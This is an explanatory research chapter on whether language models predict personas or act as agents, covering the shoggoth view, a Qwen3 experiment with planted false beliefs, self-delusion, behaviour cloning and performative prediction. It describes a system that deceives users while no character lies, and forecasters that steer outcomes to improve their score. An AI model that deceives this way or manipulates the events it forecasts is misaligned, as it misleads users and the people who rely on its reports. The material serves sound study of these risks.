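The persona selection model leaves open whether the Assistant accounts for all of a chatbot's goal-directed behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only while that serves them. This is the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster from horror fiction that has become a popular image for language models. At the other end, the network is like an operating system or a set of physical laws. It runs the Assistant but has no goals, so all the goals belong to the character.

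In an intermediate case, the network might have acquired a simple mechanism for choosing which character to simulate. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to simulate a well-informed character who lies, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case no character would be lying, so someone who examined only the characters' honesty would miss that the system as a whole deceives the user.

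The coin experiment doesn't show which of these views is right. The network itself might have absorbed the Assistant's preferences, or the Assistant's traits might have carried over into how the network portrays the user. The network might also have learned to predict stories that turn out the way the Assistant would like.

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect that personas explain most of the behaviour. Post-training may mainly draw out abilities that the base model already had. And since the network can already simulate people with goals, adapting one of them is an easier way to earn reward than developing a new kind of agency. But networks that learn Go by reinforcement learning alone become very good without any human character to copy, so other kinds of agency are possible. Longer reinforcement learning gives a language model more opportunity to develop them. The researchers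 didn't notice this persona theory becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they remain unsure whether it will hold.

### Would Qwen repeat a mistake it expects of Qwen?

If a network predicts its persona, it should reproduce the persona's mistakes, even when it has the information to avoid them. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, describes a test of this on an open model from Alibaba. The test resembles the comparison between what a writer believes about a path and where the path really goes, but the researchers used training documents instead of changing activations.

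Researchers compared two hypotheses about Qwen3. On the predictor hypothesis, the network predicts what the character Qwen3 would say, including its errors. On the "just-persona" hypothesis, there is no predictor separate from the character. The network pursues Qwen3's values using everything it knows, so it should avoid stating something it has learned is false.

The researchers generated about 20,000 documents, averaging 1,000 tokens each, which said that Qwen3 holds a certain false belief and also gave the truth. One set said that Qwen3 wrongly believes the enzyme pyruvate dehydrogenase doesn't need lipoic acid to work. The researchers mixed these documents with twice as many ordinary web pages and trained the model on the mixture. None of the documents showed Qwen3 answering a question about the enzyme.

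They then asked the model questions about the enzyme and about Qwen's errors under five conditions, which differed in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation. They told the model that it was Qwen3, told it the same in a longer prompt styled like a commercial product's, told it to imitate Qwen3 as well as it could, told it that it was Claude, or gave it no system prompt. The Claude prompt served as a control, because if the model also repeated the error as Claude, the training might simply have given it a false belief about the enzyme.

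With every prompt, the model said that Qwen gets the enzyme wrong. But it repeated the error itself more often when the prompt told it that it was Qwen3, and most often when told to imitate Qwen3. In one answer as Qwen3, it said that the enzyme works without lipoic acid and invented recent research to explain how. As Claude, it correctly said that the enzyme can't. (The researchers chose these two answers because they were extreme.)

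The effect was weaker when the error could hurt someone. Nickel carbonyl, a highly poisonous compound, can form at room temperature, but one set of documents said that Qwen3 thinks it forms only in hot industrial conditions. The model repeated this error less often than the one about lipoic acid. Two other dangerous errors about chemicals also produced little effect, but so did a harmless one about haemoglobin, so harm can't be the only thing that matters. Another set of documents said that Qwen3 thinks the Great Wall of China is visible from space, and the model repeated this common myth just as often when told it was Claude.

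The researchers also tried putting documents into the conversation, up to 30,000 tokens at a time, instead of training on them. The model then said that Qwen3 had the false belief, but it didn't repeat the error itself with any of the system prompts. The researchers suggest that safety training may have taught it not to pick up odd behaviour from a conversation, and they admit that the set-up was unnatural.

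They conclude that Qwen3-32B behaves to some extent like a predictor of its persona, but is mostly well described as just Qwen3. They had thought a much stronger effect was plausible, so they call the result negative. The weaker effect for harmful errors counts against a pure predictor, which would not avoid an answer merely because it was dangerous. A commenter suggested that the network may still predict the persona while a separate mechanism suppresses false or harmful statements, and proposed testing traits that developers were unlikely to have trained against, such as favourite colours. In a similar test by the researchers, the model was trained on documents stating that Qwen often uses the name "Thorne". It then used the name more when the prompt identified it as Qwen.

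That result could instead come from instruction following, an explanation the researchers consider very plausible. Developers train chat models to follow their system prompts, including prompts that assign a character, so the model may take "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to behave the way people say Qwen3 behaves. The prompt with the largest effect was an explicit instruction to imitate Qwen3.

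The results without a system prompt seem to favour it. The model is still Qwen3 without the prompt, so a network that predicted its own persona should still repeat Qwen3's errors, yet it repeated the lipoic acid error less than it did with the Qwen prompts. That isn't conclusive, because without a name in the prompt the network may be less certain which assistant to predict. The researchers propose to settle this by training the model to identify itself as Qwen3 with no system prompt. If it then repeated the lipoic acid error as often as it did with the Qwen prompts, the system prompt couldn't be the reason.

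## What goes wrong when predictions are used as actions?

People can put a network to a new use without changing its parameters. AlphaGo, which beat the European Go champion Fan Hui in 2015, is an example. Its developers trained a network to predict human moves, then used it to choose moves in games and to guide a search, and measured the results.

The network learned from nearly 30 million positions in games between strong players on an online server. For each position, training raised the probability of the move the human had played, whether or not that player went on to win. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) reported in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that the network predicted the human's move in 57.0% of new positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. They called it a policy network, although they trained it to minimise log loss,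 like a base model.

When the network chose moves by itself, it had an Elo rating of 1517. The full program, which combined the same network with a search, a second network that judged positions, and quick simulated games, reached 2890. A player rated 230 points higher wins 79% of games, so a player rated 1373 points higher wins nearly all of them.

The developers also trained a copy of the network further by reinforcement learning, with a reward for winning. When both networks chose moves directly, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. But the original, which was trained only to predict people's moves, worked better inside the full program. The program's search gives each move a bonus proportional to the network's probability for it, so it spends little time on moves with low probabilities. Silver and colleagues suggest that the original worked better because people consider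 a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

More accurate predictions didn't always lead to better play either. The table compares three versions of the prediction network. Each played against the version AlphaGo used in its matches, first by choosing moves directly and then by guiding AlphaGo's search.

| Version | Human moves predicted | Games won choosing directly | Games won guiding the search | Time per position |
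|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match version | 55.4% | 50% | 50% | 4.8 ms |
| Larger network | 55.9% | 67% | 55% | 7.1 ms |
| Larger network, averaged over eight views of the board | 57.0% | 69% | 5% | 55.3 ms |

Averaging over rotated and reflected views of the board made the forecasts more accurate and the direct play slightly stronger. But it took more than ten times as long as the match version, so the search could examine far fewer positions in the time available.

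In Go, both players see the whole board, so the network gets the same information about a position as the people whose moves it learned to predict. Using a network's predictions as actions can cause a more basic error when the people it learned to predict knew something that isn't in its input.

### Mistaking a guess for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the error with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model then learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

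Half of the records read "box 1, prize" and the other half "box 2, prize", so none contains a frog. A well-trained model therefore correctly assigns each box a probability of one half and, given the expert's choice, correctly forecasts a prize with certainty.

Now suppose the model chooses a box by sampling from its own probabilities, and it draws box 1. The draw is unrelated to where the prize is, so the chance of finding the prize is one half. But the text so far looks exactly like the start of an expert's record, so the model again predicts a prize with certainty, as it would have if it had drawn box 2.

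Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. The correct forecast treats the choice as an intervention, written do(a), which means that somebody has set the choice from outside and it is no evidence about its usual causes. Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the box that the model opens. Then

$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\, P(\theta \mid a) = 1,$$

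$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(a)) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\, P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The formulas differ only in the last factor. In the top formula, the choice of box changes the probability that the prize is in each box, as it should if an informed expert chose. In the bottom formula, the choice leaves those probabilities unchanged.

The records don't show which formula to use. Suppose a host had waited for each choice and then put the prize in the chosen box. The records would look the same, but choosing box 1 would then guarantee a prize, so $P(\text{prize} \mid do(a))$ would be 1. We can distinguish the two cases by learning how the boxes were filled or by running an experiment, but not by training a larger network or collecting more records like these.

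The model may not correct itself even after it sees some results, because the error can outweigh them. Ortega and colleagues describe a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

Suppose a model of this expert pulls arm 3 first and wins nothing. A losing pull is three times as likely on a bad arm as on the best one, so the probability that arm 3 is the best should fall from 20% to 8%. But an expert is six times as likely to pull a given arm if it is the best. If the model treats its own pull as an expert's, this factor of six outweighs the factor of three, and the probability rises to 33% despite the loss.

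Arm 1 was the best arm in the published runs. When the model treated its pulls as evidence, it found arm 1 in only one of three runs. In another, it pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, and in the remaining run it settled mostly on arm 2. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, it tried several arms at first and came to favour arm 1 in all three runs.

The error disappears if the model's input includes everything relevant that the expert knew. Once the record includes the prize's location, the choice of box adds no information about it, and the two formulas agree. Indirect evidence can also be enough. If the frog always croaks and the input includes which box the sound comes from, the prize's location doesn't need to be stated. Ortega and colleagues think rich observations make the error negligible in many practical settings.

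Text often leaves out what its writer knew. Suppose a base model is trained on an archive of trail descriptions, which guides wrote each morning after checking which path was open. The model samples "left" at the fork, then continues with "The path is clear today". That was true whenever a guide wrote "left", but the model hasn't checked the path. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". It then predicts the next tokens of a text that names Maxwell as the author. People who write such texts usually know who the author is, so the model repeats the mistake with more confidence.

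In a conversation, the user's words are evidence and the model's own words are interventions, but both reach the network as the same kind of token. A chat model's formatting marks who wrote what, and the experiments on models' uncertainty about their own text suggest that the network can sometimes recognise its own writing without that formatting. The network therefore has some of the information it needs to treat the two differently, but this doesn't show that it uses the information correctly.

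If an expert is available during training, developers can correct the error. They let the model choose a box, leave that choice in the record, and compute the log loss on the box that the expert would have chosen. The model then learns how the expert acts after choices that carry no information about where the prize is. Recordings alone are not enough, because if the model opens box 2 where the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. The software can't switch to a recording that starts with box 2, because the prize may have been somewhere else that day.

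### Allowing for somebody else's mistakes

A model can also mispredict its own later actions. Douglas and colleagues show this with a game in which a player lays three cards, each a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart has a 50% chance of winning, and every other sequence loses.

Suppose a model learns from records of card games in which the players chose every card at random. The developer wants it to play to win, so the software puts a marker for success at the start of a new record, and the model predicts the cards of a player who wins. This is a common way to turn a predictor into a policy.

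Of the random players who started with a diamond, only a quarter won, because the next two cards also had to be diamonds. Of those who started with a heart, half won. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\diamondsuit \text{ first} \mid \text{win}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \frac13.$$

A model asked for a winner's cards starts with a heart two times in three. This is the right prediction about the random players, since two-thirds of the winners did start with a heart, but it is the wrong way for the model to play. After a first diamond, every winning record continues with two more, so the model would always play them and win. It still usually starts with a heart because random players who start with a diamond usually fail to play two more, a mistake the model would never make.

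Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. The forecast of success assumes one policy for the remaining cards, but the model then follows another. The model's action is misleading evidence about who is playing, whereas in self-delusion it is misleading evidence about a hidden fact.

The example depends on luck. If every sequence of cards either always won or always lost, a model that played like past winners would always win. But players who start with a heart need luck to win, and copying the cards that past winners played doesn't make the model as lucky as they were. The same problem arose in the earlier example, where the ferry runs on half of all days and an app fitted to successful trips recommended it too often.

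### Retraining on the model's own games

Suppose the developer now lets this model play, keeps the games it wins, and trains it on those. Let $p$ be the current probability of starting with a diamond. The model always wins after a diamond and wins half the time after a heart, so among its winning games the share that start with a diamond is

$$p' = \frac{p}{p + \tfrac12 (1-p)} = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

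Starting from 1/3, this gives 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Each round doubles the odds of a diamond.

| Player | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players in the records | 1/2 | 37.5% |
| Model asked for a winner's cards | 1/3 | 66.7% |
| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 75.0% |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 83.3% |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 90.0% |

The chance of winning rises at every step, even though the first step makes the model less likely to open with the best card. Retraining reverses that drop because the games now show what happens when this model, rather than a random player, plays on after a diamond.

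Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating the procedure leads to an optimal policy. They assume a game with a fixed number of steps, finitely many situations and actions, and rules that never change. The player sees the current situation, and the only reward is a win or a loss at the end. The starting policy must give every action a nonzero probability in every situation, and each round of retraining must reproduce the winners' behaviour exactly.

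With only one decision to make, the proof takes a line. If $\pi_0(a)$ is the starting probability of an action and $P(\text{win} \mid a)$ its chance of success, then after $k$ rounds

$$\pi_k(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, P(\text{win} \mid a)^k.$$

If an action has less than the best chance of success, its probability shrinks towards zero relative to that of the best action. In a game with several decisions, the same argument applies to the last decision first, then to each earlier one in turn.

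The guarantee holds only in the limit. If the three-card model had initially picked a diamond one time in a million, it would take about 20 doublings to make a diamond as likely as a heart. A real training run that sampled a few thousand games would probably never include a diamond.

Douglas and colleagues also tested retraining with noughts and crosses. They trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games and asked it to win against an opponent who moved at random. A win scored 1 and a draw one half. When the model moved first, it averaged 0.71 before retraining, 0.82 after one round of retraining on its own games and 0.83 after two. When it moved second, its average rose from 0.62 to 0.68.

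Incoherence, measured as the KL divergence between the model's moves with and without a request to win, didn't fall steadily. For the first player, it fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a fall only in the limit. Still, the experiment gives stronger evidence that retraining improved the play than that greater coherence caused the improvement.

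AlphaGo's successor used a related procedure on a much larger scale. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues began with a network that played at random. Like Leela's network, it learned to predict the choices of a search, and each improved version guided the next search. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted human moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. This procedure uses a search to find better moves, while Douglas and colleagues select winning games, but in both cases the network learns from games that a version of itself has played.

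### When retraining removes the delusion

Retraining also helps in the example of the prize and the frog. If we let the model choose boxes, refill them at random each time and record what it finds, half of the new records will contain a frog. The model's choices are independent of where the prize is, so in these records the ordinary probability $P(\text{prize} \mid a)$ is one half, the same value the intervention formula gave. A model trained on these records forecasts correctly without being told what the expert knew or that its choices are interventions.

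Douglas and colleagues tested this with a simulated padlock that has 15 switches. Ten switches have the same correct setting in every game, and the correct setting of the other five changes from game to game. The experts in the training data know the full code, so the lock opens once they have flipped every switch that was set wrong. A small transformer can learn the ten fixed settings from these games, but not the five that change. When it plays, it flips some of the five more or less at random, then predicts that the lock has opened, because that is what happened when experts flipped them.

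The researchers measured the delusion as the KL divergence between the model's forecast that the lock had opened and the true probability. Training the model on its own games, with the failures marked as failures, reduced this divergence from 1.386 to 0.177. The share of games in which the model opened the lock rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because the retraining taught the model that it often fails but didn't teach it the missing part of the code. A player who sets the ten fixed switches correctly and then flips each of the other five once tries six of the 32 possible settings, and so opens the lock 19% of the time.

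The demonstrations were still useful, since a model that learned only from random play opened the lock in 0.05% of games. Douglas and colleagues suggest that it is efficient to learn the structure of a task from experts first and then remove the delusion, which takes less data.

All of this depends on real outcomes. If a model's guesses about Maxwell go back into the training text and nobody checks who wrote the paper, the new text will always match the guesses. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining a language model on a web full of its own writing would only confirm its delusions.

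### A small loss on every token

So far we have assumed that the model predicts its training data perfectly. If such a model writes a whole text by itself, the text has the same distribution as the archive. It might describe a person opening box 1 and finding a prize, and that would be a flawless imitation of the records. Problems begin when the model's output is used to open a real box.

An imperfect predictor can go wrong even when it writes the whole text. *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* gives an extreme example, a good language model with one added token that never occurs in the archive. At every position until this token appears, the model gives it a probability of 1% and scales the other probabilities down to make room. Once the token has appeared, the model repeats it for ever.

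On the archive, this costs $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01 nats per token, which would be easy to overlook in an average loss. The repetition costs nothing, because the token never appears there. But when the model writes 1,000 tokens of its own, the probability that the new token turns up is

$$1 - 0.99^{1000} = 0.99996.$$

Almost none of the long texts the model writes could have come from the archive. The loss doesn't depend on what happens after the token, so the developer could make the model do anything from that point on.

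The increase in loss looks small only because it is averaged over tokens. Over a document of 1,000 tokens, it adds up to about 10 nats, so the model assigns the document only 0.00004 times the probability it should. A 1,000-token text written by the model has the same chance of avoiding the bad token.

Training would probably remove this fault, because lowering the token's probability reduces the loss at every position. Greenblatt gives another example that training wouldn't fix. Suppose the first 30 tokens of every document are a cryptographic hash of the next 30. The hash is easy to compute from the text, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the hash. A network reading the archive can only treat those 60 tokens as random, though after the sixtieth it can check that the hash matches the text, as it always does.

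When the network writes its own document, it has to produce the hash first and then can't find a text that matches it. After 60 tokens, it could detect the mismatch and start to produce text unlike any document in the archive. Prediction training would never penalise this, since no document in the archive has a mismatch. The example is artificial, but people sometimes recognise poor writing that they couldn't improve, and a network might be able to do the same with its own writing.

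The repetition that language models sometimes fall into may be an everyday case of the same gap, though Greenblatt isn't confident of it.

### How errors grow with length

Robotics researchers met this problem before it arose in language models. A car that learns to steer from recordings of a good driver may drift slightly towards the edge of the road. The recordings contain few examples of a car in that position, so the car's next prediction is worse and it drifts further. Training a policy to predict an expert's recorded actions is called behaviour cloning. Next-token training is a special case in which the expert is whoever wrote the text.

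In 2010 Ross and Bagnell showed how much such drift can reduce a policy's reward. Suppose a walker follows a cloned policy along a trail with a fork at every step, and at each fork the policy has a 0.1% chance of choosing differently from the expert. After one wrong turn, the walker never finds the trail again and gets no reward for the remaining steps. The expected loss is the reward from about 0.05 steps on a trail with 10 forks, and from about 4.9 steps on a trail with 100. Making the trail ten times as long increases the loss nearly ninetyfold, because the walker has more chances to go wrong and can lose more steps after each wrong turn. For small error rates, the loss grows roughly with the square of the trail's length.

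The expected loss grows with the square of the number of forks on the assumption that the walker can't get back after a wrong turn. If a wrong turn adds only a couple of steps, the loss grows in proportion to the number of forks. A policy can learn to recover only if its training data include situations that follow its own mistakes. The DAgger algorithm, from 2011, collects such data by letting the learner act and asking the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches.

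For more than a decade, researchers took the square to be the normal price of learning from recordings alone. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it often isn't. Let $n$ be the number of complete demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies that the learner can choose from, and $R$ the largest total reward an episode can give. If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, a policy trained with log loss falls short of the expert by at most

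$$8R \, \frac{\ln (2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The length of the episode doesn't appear. With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the shortfall is at most 8.5% of the total reward, whether the trail has 10 forks or 10,000. If each step can earn a reward of 1, then $R$ is the number of steps, and the bound grows in proportion to the length, not to its square.

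The proof is based on whole episodes. If the learner and the expert start in the same place, they see the same situations until they first choose differently. So the chance that the learner ever departs from the expert is the same whether measured along the expert's route or the learner's own. Log loss, summed over an episode, directly bounds this chance.

This is consistent with the walker example, which held the error rate at each fork fixed while the trail got longer. Foster and colleagues instead hold the number of demonstrations fixed. A demonstration of a longer trail includes more forks, so the learner's error rate at each one can fall.

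They confirmed the result with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, where longer episodes didn't widen the gap between learner and expert. In a task that required closing brackets in the right order, the gap grew with length. They attribute this to the task itself, because longer strings need a more complicated policy.

The theorem requires the network to use the same parameters at every step, as transformers do. It also requires a predictable expert, but writers vary their choices, and for such experts the shortfall shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations. If every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the text's length, and in the worst case even asking the expert for help doesn't avoid this. If the text gets a single score at the end, its length still doesn't affect the number needed.

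The most doubtful condition is that one of the learner's candidate policies must match the expert exactly. No network of limited size can match the distribution of all the text on the internet. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens without this condition. They measured the distance between two distributions over whole texts by

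$$D^2(p, q) = \sum_x \left( \sqrt{p(x)} - \sqrt{q(x)} \right)^2,$$

which is 0 if the distributions are the same and 2 if they have no text in common. (For texts of 1,000 tokens, Greenblatt's model with the extra token is at a distance of 1.99 from the archive.)

Rohatgi and colleagues found cases in which the best available network is at a distance of $\varepsilon^2$ from the archive, but next-token training picks one whose distance grows like $\varepsilon^2$ times the number of tokens, because that network is better token by token. They also proved that any objective that adds up separate scores for each token can suffer this growth.

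The training data contain enough information to avoid this problem. A method that compares whole sequences would stay within a constant factor of the best network, but it takes far too much computation to be practical. For a simplified class of language models, Rohatgi and colleagues also showed that no efficient algorithm can do much better than next-token training in general, under a standard assumption from cryptography. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how much accuracy a particular language model loses over a long answer.

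### What a policy needs besides good predictions

Low log loss shows that a model's probabilities match text that somebody else produced. A developer who uses the model as a policy also needs its actions to have the results that the text suggests, and needs it to handle the situations those actions lead to. The text can't guarantee either, because it records someone else's actions.

Training on the model's own attempts closes part of this gap, because the new data record what happens when the model acts. The choices in the data no longer reflect an expert's hidden knowledge, the later moves are the model's own, and the consequences of its small mistakes are included. Reinforcement learning on a language model's own answers shares these features, and Douglas and colleagues suggest this may be one reason it makes assistants more capable. Their evidence comes from small games, and they leave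 tests on full-scale language models to future work.

Ortega and colleagues point out that when the expert has information the network lacks, neither a more powerful network nor more demonstrations will remove the resulting error. Better prediction does bring the network's actions closer to the expert's when the only problem is imperfect imitation.

Retraining can't provide that information either. After any number of rounds with the prize and the frog, the model still finds the prize half the time. It can learn at most to stop predicting a prize with certainty, and only if somebody opens the box. If the human raters who score a model's answers can't tell whether Maxwell wrote the paper, they may reward a confident "Maxwell" as much as the truth.

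## What changes when a model's outputs affect what it sees later?

When the three-card player trains on its own winning games, its choices partly determine what it learns next. A model's outputs can affect what it sees later in four ways, and a different set of these applies at each stage of a language model's training and use.

| Loop | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
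| The model's tokens re-enter its context | No | Yes | Yes |
| Users or tools reply to them | No | Only if training includes tools or other speakers | Yes |
| Outputs become training data | Only through text by earlier models | Yes | Only if developers train on them later |
| A forecast changes the event | No | Only if people act on it before the event | Yes, if people act on it |

The first loop runs whenever a chatbot writes an answer, but not in pretraining, where the archive supplies every token.

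In the second loop, the model reads text that comes from elsewhere but depends on its earlier outputs. For example, when a coding agent edits a file and runs the tests, its edit affects the error message it reads next. Lu and colleagues' agents encountered this loop in training because the household game responded to each action. A model that solves one mathematics problem and receives one score doesn't encounter this loop in training.

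Reinforcement learning depends on the third loop, since it trains the model on responses the model has just written. Pretraining can include a slower version when people publish a model's text on the web and developers collect it to train the next model. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) describes the same feedback in "self-evolving" language models, where the deployed model affects the data used for retraining and the retrained model changes the data again.

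In the fourth loop, a forecast affects the event it predicts. A traffic app that forecasts a jam may send enough drivers another way to prevent it. Training on old questions leaves this loop out, because a forecast can't change an event that is already over. Ye and colleagues' forecaster, for example, learned from a dated news archive.

### When the best policy is a predictor

In Marcus Hutter's theory of universal agents, the loops make the probability of each observation depend on the agent's actions. His AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent that learns to act in an unknown environment. At each step $t$, the agent outputs an action $y_t$, then receives an observation $x_t$ and a loss $\ell$. The function $\mu$ gives the probability of each observation, given everything that has happened so far.

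The best agent minimises its expected total loss and takes its own later choices into account. With two steps, it has to find

$$\min_{y_1} \sum_{x_1} \mu(x_1 \mid y_1) \Big[ \ell(x_1, y_1) + \min_{y_2} \sum_{x_2} \mu(x_2 \mid x_1, y_1, y_2)\, \ell(x_2, y_2) \Big].$$

The first action affects both observations as well as the loss at the first step, so it may be worth accepting a loss at that step to make the second one easier.

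Hutter calls an environment passive if the agent's output doesn't influence it. The actions then drop out of $\mu$, and the expression splits in two:

$$\min_{y_1} \sum_{x_1} \mu(x_1)\, \ell(x_1, y_1) \;+\; \sum_{x_1} \mu(x_1) \min_{y_2} \sum_{x_2} \mu(x_2 \mid x_1)\, \ell(x_2, y_2).$$

The second part no longer contains $y_1$, so minimising the immediate expected loss at every step is optimal for the agent. Depending on the loss, this means naming the most likely next symbol or, with a proper scoring rule, reporting the true probability. Hutter's *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments* states the result for any number of steps, provided that the loss at each step also doesn't depend on earlier actions.

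Pretraining on a fixed archive meets these conditions. The network's output affects the loss but not which token comes next. Even an ideal agent that could plan a million tokens ahead would gain nothing by planning, so its probabilities would be those of an ideal predictor.

The match is less exact when the agent doesn't know $\mu$, because it then has to learn that its guesses have no effect. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter considers a sequence generated by a program of $K$ bits. A pure predictor makes a number of mistakes at most proportional to $K$, but for the agent Hutter could prove only a limit proportional to $2^K$. For a 20-bit program, the two limits are about 20 and about a million, up to constant factors. Hutter strongly suspects that a much better limit exists for the agent, but says he has only weak arguments for it.

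Outside passive environments, a single action can affect every later reward. In another of Hutter's examples, the agent's first action leads either to heaven, where every later reward is 1, or to hell, where every later reward is 0. The problem has two versions, which differ in which action leads to heaven. The agent can't know which version it is in before it acts, so no single policy does well in both. A predictor of a fixed sequence doesn't face this difficulty, because its guesses don't affect which symbols come next.

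### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A system that outputs only forecasts can still affect its environment. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the word to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance changes the world by being spoken.

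Perdomo and colleagues write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that result when people act on a model with parameters $\theta$. They then define two kinds of good model:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\, \ell(Z; \theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z; \theta).$$

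A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data it causes, so retraining on those data returns the same model. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) says that nothing in the data can refute the model's optimality. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that it would itself cause.

Suppose a ferry sails in the evening only if enough walkers are waiting. An app publishes a probability $p$ that it will sail. A higher forecast brings more walkers to the pier, and the ferry then sails with probability

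$$f(p) = 0.3 + 0.6p.$$

If the app's first forecast is 30%, the ferry sails on 48% of evenings. The developer retrains the app on those records, so it forecasts 48%, and the ferry then sails on 58.8% of evenings. The next two rounds raise that share to 65.3% and 69.2%. Each round removes 40% of the remaining distance to 75%, where the process settles because a forecast of 75% leads the ferry to sail on 75% of evenings ($0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.75 = 0.75$).

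The app could get a lower log loss by saying about 95%:

| Forecast | How often the ferry sails | Entropy of the outcome | Error in the forecast (KL divergence) | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 48% | 0.692 | 0.071 | 0.763 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.562 | 0 | 0.562 |
| 95% | 87% | 0.386 | 0.048 | 0.434 |

The app can reduce the entropy of the ferry's timetable, because a ferry that nearly always sails is easier to predict, whereas no network can reduce the entropy of a fixed archive. Saying 95% when the true figure is 87% adds 0.048 nats to the app's loss, but the more regular sailings reduce it by 0.176. The app is steering the event when it says 95%, even though it is scored only on the accuracy of its forecasts.

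On a fixed archive, every strictly proper scoring rule has the same best forecast, but here the best forecast depends on the rule. With the Brier score, the app's average loss is $0.3 - 0.2p^2$, which is lowest when the app forecasts that the ferry is certain to sail ($p = 1$), even though the ferry then sails on only 90% of evenings.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can even converge to a stable forecast with the highest loss of any available. Suppose the ferry sailed with probability $0.2 + 0.6p$ when the forecast was $p$. Retraining would settle at 50%, with a Brier score of 0.25. Lower scores are better, and every other forecast would score lower, with a minimum of 0.20 at 0% and 100%.

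Retraining doesn't always settle. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with no flat parts) and the data respond weakly enough to the model. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that it can diverge if any one of these conditions fails, and lists language modelling among the areas where such feedback loops now occur. Suppose an app forecasts a crowd at a lake with probability $p$, and the forecast keeps so many people away that the actual chance of a crowd is $1 - p$. If the app's first forecast is 30%, retraining will change it to 70%, then back to 30%, and will never reach 50%, the forecast that would be correct.

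Sometimes no forecast can be correct. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. If forecasters put the chance of many infections above 50%, the government imposes social distancing and infections stay low. Otherwise the government does nothing and infections rise. Every forecast is therefore wrong. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, points out that captains who warn of icebergs don't have this problem, because icebergs don't respond to warnings. A trusted market forecaster may have it, because investors respond to the predictions and may make them wrong.

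There can also be several correct forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run becomes

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9).$$

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be correct. Retraining leads to 10% from any first forecast below 60%, and to 90% from any first forecast above it. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same log loss, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the one that probably saves the bank.

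### Which training processes reward steering?

The slope of the ferry app's log loss has two parts:

$$\frac{dL}{dp} = \frac{p - f(p)}{p(1-p)} \;+\; f'(p)\, \ln \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

The first part is the effect of changing the forecast while the sailings stay the same, and the second is the effect of changing the sailings. At a forecast of 75%, the first part is zero and the second is −0.66, so raising the forecast by one percentage point would lower the loss by about 0.007 nats.

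Ordinary retraining uses only the first part. The software reads the sailings from a log and treats them as fixed, so it stops at 75%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when the software holds outcomes fixed, both full retraining and small gradient steps converge to correct forecasts under suitable conditions.

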